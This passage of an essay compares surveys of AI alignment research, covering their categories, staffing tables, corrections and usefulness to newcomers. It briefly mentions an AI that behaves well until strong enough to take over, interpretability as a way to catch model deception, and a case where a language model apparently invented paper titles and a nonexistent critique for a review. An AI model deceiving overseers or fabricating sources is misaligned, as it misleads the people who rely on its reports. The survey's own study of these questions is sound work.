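Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda appears in all three reviews. It includes infra-Bayesianism, which Larks had left out partly because its author listed no institution. Kosoy wants a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and the AI systems we want. Researchers could use it to define what it means for an AI system to be aligned with a person, to translate between the system's concepts and ours, and to work out what training would produce an aligned system.

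| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTEs | 2, corrected from 3–6 | 3 | 3 |
| People named | Kosoy | Kosoy, Diffractor | Kosoy, Diffractor, Gergely Szücs |
| Funders | MIRI, MATS, Effective Ventures, Lightspeed | EA Funds, Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA | Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA, UK AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving |
| Announced funding | Unknown | $123,000 | Not collected |
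| Critique cited | Matolcsi | Matolcsi | Matolcsi |

The 2023 edition originally estimated that the agenda had 3 to 6 full-time staff. Kosoy commented that it had about two, plus another major contributor, and that two funders were missing. Leech corrected the figure and added the funders. Few people outside such a small group could have spotted the error.

The 2024 entry lists ARIA, a British government research agency, as a funder, but according to a footnote its support was indirect. ARIA was paying Kosoy for work on a different agenda, Guaranteed Safe AI, which aims to build systems that can show their outputs meet a formal safety standard. The 2025 entry lists ARIA without this explanation.

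The entries would help someone contact or fund the people behind this agenda, but they are much less useful for judging whether it is making progress. They list 2024 outputs such as "Infra-Bayesian Haggling" without explaining what those outputs established. All three editions cite the same critic without describing the objection. Arb acknowledged that its coverage of critiques was "likely severely lacking", partly because technical critiques are rare.

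### Why the categories keep changing

The 2023 and 2024 reviews mainly divided research into understanding models and controlling them, with further categories for theory and for getting AI to help. In 2025 Arb Research replaced "control" and "understanding" with "black-box" and "white-box". Black-box research works on a model's behaviour without examining its internal computations, while white-box research examines them.

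The authors explained briefly that they wanted to accommodate shifts in the field, and that they now grouped agendas more by type of solution and less around charismatic people. Another reason, judging by the older editions, may be that understanding and control are hard to separate. In activation engineering, for example, researchers alter a model's internal activity to change what it does. This can test a theory about how the model works or make the model behave better, and Leech listed it under both headings in 2023. The 2024 review noted that much research on models' internals was really aimed at controlling them. It is usually easier to tell whether a method uses a model's internals than what the method is for.

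Even so, the new division is untidy. Arb filed one kind of steering under black-box safety, although its own summary describes manipulating a model's internal representations. The white-box half, which Arb admitted "isn't very conceptually clean", includes lie detectors that don't use a model's internals.

The authors also doubt that any tree of categories fits the field, since a researcher can work on several agendas and a paper can be relevant to more than one. In 2024 they found that much of the "juiciest" work had ended up under "miscellaneous", which suggested to them that either their categories were wrong or a tree was the wrong structure. They tried automatic grouping in 2025, but the results weren't very good, so they kept the tree and allowed people and papers to appear in several places.

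Readers can't add up the staffing estimates, because different entries may count the same people. "Pragmatic interpretability" and "Other interpretability" list the same ten names and the same estimate of 30 to 60 full-time equivalents, and the entries don't show how much the two estimates overlap.

In 2023, a commenter proposed sorting agendas into a grid with 20 cells. One axis would run from a single AI system to a society of people and AI systems, and the other from a system's design to its long-term effects on society. The grid would have shown where little work was going on, which is hard to see in a list of existing work, but someone would still have had to decide which cell each agenda belonged in.

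### Errors and corrections

Leech warned that the 2023 edition probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims, and added, "Shouting at us is encouraged." Readers found some. One researcher was surprised to see a $68,000 grant beside his name, since Lightspeed had turned him down. Leech had heard that another fund, whose software Lightspeed was using, had posted the awards too early. About a week later, Lightspeed told the researcher that he would get a grant after all because a donor had given more money.

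Another reader objected to the heading "prosaic alignment" because Paul Christiano had coined the term for methods of aligning prosaic AI, meaning AI built with familiar techniques, and had not meant that the methods were prosaic. The 2024 review made the same point in a footnote. Its authors renamed the category "iterative alignment" because they thought people should be able to endorse the names given to their work. The 2024 review also omitted the earlier entry for Steve Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social instincts, but the authors restored it after he mentioned this in the comments.

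The worst known error is in the 2025 edition. Someone from AE Studio, a consultancy that also does alignment research, pointed out that all three papers in the section on AE Studio had invented titles, such as "Learning Representations of Alignment", though the links led to real AE Studio work. The section also cited a nonexistent critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", with "example-critique" in its web address. Arb has since replaced the invented titles with the real ones and left the line for critiques blank.

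The commenter thought a language model had made up the titles, and wondered how many other sections had the same problem. That seems likely, though the authors said they gave language models only one simple task at a time and watched the results closely. The invented critique was the more harmful mistake, because a reader who didn't click on it would have believed somebody had published an objection.

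Smaller errors remain. Arb credits a paper on inoculation prompting (telling a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards) to Nevan Wichers and colleagues in one section, but to Said Boulite and colleagues in the section on synthetic data. The review also lists different authors for a paper on unsupervised elicitation in the two places where it appears. Anyone using the review to cite a paper should check the paper itself.

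### Work outside LessWrong

One commenter on the 2023 edition complained that listing a few projects "familiar to the LessWrong crowd" just reinforced the bubble. The commenter said the review had left out, for example, 16 academic projects on safe machine learning that the US National Science Foundation had funded with grants of $250,000 to $800,000.

Leech replied that the site had been biased against social questions a year earlier but no longer was, and that he had left out policy and governance because the post was already unmanageable. Of the academics on the list, he thought only Sharon Li was doing work relevant to artificial general intelligence. The commenter had read the project abstracts and thought most were potentially relevant. They added that Open Philanthropy, which cared about advanced AI, had helped evaluate the applications.

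Leech's case for leaving out policy was reasonable, but he seems to have dismissed the academics too quickly. The 2024 edition gave the programme its own entry, which included Li among the names and listed $18 million in grants for the year. The reviewers had searched beyond LessWrong and the Forum but admitted that academic work was still hard to discover.

The 2025 search went further, and Arb included the word "steerability" because some academics use it in place of "alignment". But a keyword search still favours people who use the field's vocabulary. If a control engineer proved something useful without mentioning AI safety, Arb would find the paper only through another source. Arb also conceded that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that someone could already write a paper about.

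### The 2025 essay and plans for a live version

The first two editions included editorials. In 2023 Leech wrote that the big companies seemed to be relying entirely on scalable oversight, and in 2024 the authors saw a continuing shift from alignment towards control. The 2025 editorial grew to about 6,000 words, so Leech published it separately as "AI in 2025: gestalt", ten days before the review. The 2025 review therefore contains the list of agendas without most of the interpretation.

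Since 2023, readers have also asked for a version that researchers could update themselves, such as a wiki or a public code repository. Arb put the data and software for the 2025 edition in a public repository, and Ozzie Gooen and the research group QURI built a website for browsing it. An author said in the comments that the team was thinking of making the review "real-time rather than annual".

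Neither a live version nor a 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, though the previous edition didn't come out until mid-December. Arb Research expects the field to eventually grow too large for anyone to cover by hand in this much detail, even with help from language models.

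## How newcomers use the surveys, and where they mislead

Leech expected readers to search his review, which only works for someone who already knows what to search for. Neel Nanda didn't know that when he started trying to become an alignment researcher. He spent about a year trying and found the field confusing, which he said was common. Some alignment researchers wrote papers on decision theory and others trained language models to summarise text, and a beginner could read about both without seeing what they had in common.

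Nanda (2021), in *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape*, tried to fix this by sorting research according to the motivation behind it. He thought people did such different work because they were reasoning about a technology nobody had invented yet, and held different beliefs about it. He called that technology AGI, for artificial general intelligence, and used the term loosely for any AI powerful enough to worry about. His longer draft, *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, defines five kinds of work:

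- *Addressing threat models*: start from a specific story of how AGI could cause a catastrophe, and work on what would prevent it.
- *Agendas to build safe AGI*: make a specific plan for building it safely, then test the plan and look for its limits.
- *Robustly good approaches*: do work that would help in many possible futures, without relying on one story.
- *De-confusion*: clarify concepts such as intelligence and values, because work that rests on muddled concepts may be useless.
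- *Field-building*: recruit capable people now, so that they are ready when the problems become clearer.

One of Nanda's threat models, taken from Paul Christiano, is "you get what you measure". Developers have to train AI systems on things they can measure, so they might use GDP as a stand-in for human prosperity. By the time the difference became obvious, the economy might depend on those systems as heavily as it now depends on fossil fuels. Nanda put most of the big companies' work on training language models with human feedback under this heading. The scheme makes it easy to see that someone more worried about a model that behaves well until it is strong enough to take over will want different research.

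Nanda described three agendas for building safe AGI: amplification, debate, and assistance games, in which an AI system must learn what a person wants from their behavior. He first called them the most prominent agendas. A reader asked why he had left out corrigibility, the study of AI systems that let people correct them. He then reworded this to say they were the three he knew the most about, had seen the most work on, and thought most worth a newcomer's time. A beginner reading the original wording couldn't have known that he had chosen them on that basis.

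### A survey by organisation

Nanda's categories explain why people do the work, but not who does it or how many people do. Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland covered this in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (August 2022). Its table lists 24 organisations, academic labs and smaller projects, with the problem each one focused on, its approach and its size. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had three researchers, for example, and OpenAI had about 30 working on alignment and 100 on making AI more capable. A longer entry on each group follows, usually with the motivation for its work and at least one author's opinion of it.

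This arrangement is convenient for someone looking for a job or a mentor, but less useful for finding academic research, most of which the authors admitted they didn't know. David Krueger, who then ran a lab at Cambridge, called the lack of academic groups a "glaring oversight" in the comments, and the current version has an entry for his lab. Someone else in the discussion had spent about two hours reading academics' papers and websites, and could summarise the work quickly but found it hard to tell what had motivated it. Another commenter replied that some research with no safety motive is more relevant than research that has one. Such work is also a problem for Nanda's scheme, which has no obvious place for useful research by people who never thought about AGI.

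### Interpretability on four maps

Interpretability, the study of what a model computes internally, appears in all four surveys below, but each would give a beginner a rather different idea of it.

| Survey | Sorted by | Where interpretability appears |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2020 | Plan | As a means of catching deception, and as the basis of microscope AI |
| Nanda, 2021 | Motivation | Among the "robustly good approaches", beside robustness and forecasting |
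| Larsen and Lifland, 2022 | Organisation | Mainly under ARC, Anthropic, Conjecture and Redwood |
| Arb Research, 2025 | Method | As "white-box safety", in 14 separate entries |

Hubinger's post would make interpretability look indispensable to a student deciding whether to specialise in it. According to Larsen and Lifland, all 11 of his proposals rely on interpretability to deal with deception.

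Nanda's overview presents interpretability more as a sensible bet for people who don't know what will go wrong. It might reveal a misaligned system before anyone deploys it, or help rival developers trust each other's systems. Nanda says the case for such work rests on many rough arguments rather than one careful chain, so it can still hold if one argument fails. He disclosed that he had just joined an interpretability team at Anthropic.

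The student would learn from Larsen and Lifland that the four groups were doing quite different things. ARC worked on the theory of how to train one model to report truthfully what another believes. Anthropic's team studied neurons and the small circuits they form. Conjecture wanted methods that could answer larger questions, such as whether a model is trying to kill us. Redwood tried to fully explain particular behaviours of fairly small models. Larsen was very excited about ARC's problem but doubted that Anthropic's approach would work on AGI, because he expected larger models to be harder to interpret.

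By 2025 the same area looks like an established science with its own specialisms. The 14 entries in Arb's review list about 200 outputs, including 44 for sparse coding and 33 for reverse engineering. These entries are much better than the older surveys for finding recent papers, but a student who read only them might not realise that people disagree about whether the whole approach can work.

The entry on *Pragmatic interpretability* gives a theory of change in which researchers produce useful monitoring methods sooner by using simple tools on concrete safety problems, without waiting for a complete account of how a model works. It also names ten people readers could contact, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, though a beginner would probably do better to write to someone less famous.

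### Do newcomers actually use them?

Nanda wanted to write a good introduction for people who already knew why alignment might matter but not what researchers did. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* and its 2025 successor both list helping new researchers "orient" as one of their aims.

Other people have recommended the surveys too. LessWrong's team featured the 2023 review as a "curated" post, and the person who announced this thought such posts should come out every few months. A commenter on Larsen and Lifland's post had seen it "linked a lot, especially to newer people". Pages that link to that post include a newcomer's guide to the field, a set of suggested first steps, advice for students finishing an introductory course at the University of Michigan, and the *MATS AI Safety Strategy Curriculum* (2024), a reading list for the training programme in which Larsen wrote most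 of the post. But a link on a reading list doesn't show that students read the post or that it helped them.

Some readers have described how the surveys helped them. One commenter on *My overview of the AI alignment landscape* had read books by Stuart Russell, Nick Bostrom and others but still couldn't have told Nanda's strands of research apart. They called the post "very helpful de-confusion". A reader of *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* had been away from alignment for six months and found the review especially useful because they wanted to set up a new research agenda. Another reader, commenting on the 2025 edition, said these reviews helped them understand the field a bit better every year.

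None of these three was really a beginner. The first had read several books on the subject, the second had worked on alignment before, and the third was a regular reader. Nanda likewise described part of his audience as people who had engaged with alignment but weren't yet researching it. Someone who gave up on an 80-page list because they understood little of it probably wouldn't leave a comment. People also tend to thank authors for free work, and a reader who says a survey was useful can't easily know what they would have done without it. The reader who wanted a new agenda didn't say which one they chose, or whether the review affected the choice.

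A better test would be to give one of these surveys to a random half of the students on an introductory course. A few months later, the organisers could ask all the students to explain how two agendas differ and see which projects they had taken up.

### Can a long list pass for progress?

One commenter advised against writing the 2024 shallow review at all, arguing that its length would fool people into thinking the field had made a lot of progress. The review disagrees, but it includes the objection near the top and warns that "activity is not the same as progress" and that readers have to consider whether the work actually helps.

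This is good advice, but beginners are the least able to follow it. The 2024 review doesn't comment on quality, although it links to one researcher's opinion of the year's best work. The 2025 review prints the number of outputs beside each agenda, which beginners may mistake for a measure of how promising the agenda is. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack models to see what they do, has 57 outputs, while Scientist AI has two. The gap probably has a lot to do with how quickly each kind of work can be turned into a paper.

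A long list can also hide progress. In 2023 a commenter on the first shallow review asked whether the field had produced even one novel proof in more than ten years, or only "lenses" and subjective views. The review mentioned a proof about debate, written in the proof-checking language Lean, but only in a few words among Google DeepMind's outputs for the year, where the commenter could easily have missed it.

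### What a short entry leaves out

The commenter who asked in 2023 for an "extremely opinionated" survey thought the field had plenty of viewpoints but lacked convergence. Researchers often couldn't say what their disagreement depended on, or even whether two people making similar claims were talking about the same thing. The commenter thought an opinionated survey would help researchers find out, but accepted that it would cover some agendas much better than others and would never be "the" survey of the field.

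The 100-hour estimate in the reply shows why nobody had done this. The person who replied needed that long just to state clearly why they disagreed with one agenda, without resolving anything. The 2025 review covers more than 70 agendas. At 100 hours each, assessing them all would take at least 7,000 hours, or about three and a half years of full-time work, and many of the assessments would be out of date by the end.

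Larsen and Lifland found a compromise. They spent about 75 hours on the whole post, or roughly three hours per group, but they gave their opinions and often their reasons. Lifland had once worked at Ought, and he thought its plan to make AI safer by supervising a system's reasoning steps needed three things to go right. He put a rough probability on each, assuming the earlier ones had happened:

- Systems supervised in this way can compete with ordinary end-to-end training for building AGI: 10%.
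- They are also much better aligned, without being less capable: 3%.
- Ought builds AGI, or strongly influences whoever does: 1%.

0.10 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.00003, or 0.003%

He added that a chance this small might still be worth pursuing, given the stakes, but that the approach didn't seem to be among the most promising. (He was fairly optimistic about Ought's other aim, helping alignment researchers work faster.) The numbers are rough guesses, and Ought's staff would surely dispute them, but a beginner can see exactly where to disagree. Larks' entry on Ought gave the budget to the nearest $100,000 but included no estimates like these.

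The two authors also disagreed with each other. Lifland was somewhat more positive than Larsen about Conjecture's research into how to do alignment science, and thought this was probably because he expected AGI later. Larsen's median estimate was about ten years away, while Lifland's was 25 to 30. On Lifland's estimate, this kind of indirect research has much more time to produce results. The disagreement is useful to readers because differences over timing affect the value of many other agendas across the field.

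Three hours isn't long, though. Larsen wrote that he didn't understand one academic's research well enough to comment on it, and both authors warned that many of their opinions could easily change.

### Keeping a map up to date

Nanda abandoned his plan to expand his overview into a full series, and his longer draft is now labelled "extremely out of date". Larsen and Lifland last recorded an update in 2022. *A brief overview of AI safety alignment orgs fields* (2023) lists work and resources for new researchers and took just over 40 hours to compile. It stops at the end of 2022 and includes a request for a volunteer to continue it.

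An old survey can be worse than none for somebody planning a career. Larsen and Lifland described MIRI as a group of 11 researchers doing mathematical work on goals and agency. A student who prepared for a job there would have been disappointed two years later, when the 2024 shallow review noted, "MIRI is a policy org now." Larsen and Lifland's table also has a row for overseeing models by reading the models' written reasoning. This was then roughly one person's summer project, though others were working on the idea, and by 2025 it had become a busy agenda.

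Commenters on the 2023 review suggested several ways to prevent this. One proposed a community wiki where researchers would describe their own work, but wasn't sure how to decide which entries were legitimate, and suggested that readers could perhaps vote on them. Another proposed a set of shared documents, each covering one area and owned by a researcher in it, with one person in charge of reminding the owners to update them. LessWrong already had an editable wiki, but a commenter familiar with the site's plans said it was unclear how to get people to look at new pages. Another suggestion was an optional "novice mode" that would link the first use of each obscure term in a post to an explanation.

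These schemes would probably make the entries more current but perhaps less candid, because a researcher describing their own agenda has little reason to include the best argument against it. One commenter called the 2023 review "a rare moment of clarity", partly because such lists were now "subject to optimization pressure", presumably meaning that people would try to look good in them. A site called AI-Plans tried to address this by collecting research plans and holding events where people criticised them. Leech listed AI-Plans among earlier surveys as "mostly irrelevant", without explaining why.

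### What else a beginner could read

*Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, takes a few minutes to read. It divides the subject into eight groups and 31 topics, describes each topic in a sentence or two, and gives examples for 11 of them. Interpretability is one topic, listed alongside model editing and ways of finding out what a model really believes.

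The list covers several subjects that the Forum's surveys mostly leave out, such as privacy, model theft, watermarking and fairness, though its author considers fairness less closely tied to safety. It uses terms that a machine-learning student probably already knows, but it doesn't name the people working on each topic, estimate how many there are, or explain how the work is supposed to prevent a disaster. Its author warned that it was probably biased towards the areas they knew best. A commenter copied it into a spreadsheet and hoped others would add pointers for each topic, which would make it more like a shallow review.

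A course is probably a better start for most people. In the summer of 2026, MAIA, a student group at MIT, ran *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week introductory reading group that met weekly in small groups, with no work between meetings. It began with optional-pace lessons on machine learning, then covered trends in AI, outer alignment and inner alignment. Participants who got stuck could ask an experienced teaching assistant, which they couldn't do with a list. MATS expects its scholars to have finished an introductory course before starting its strategy readings.

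The surveys are more useful once someone knows the basic ideas and wants to find a project or a person to work with. Even then, they don't explain how to join in. A commenter on the 2025 review filled part of this gap by linking to eight groups and programmes that people could get involved with without competing for a place.
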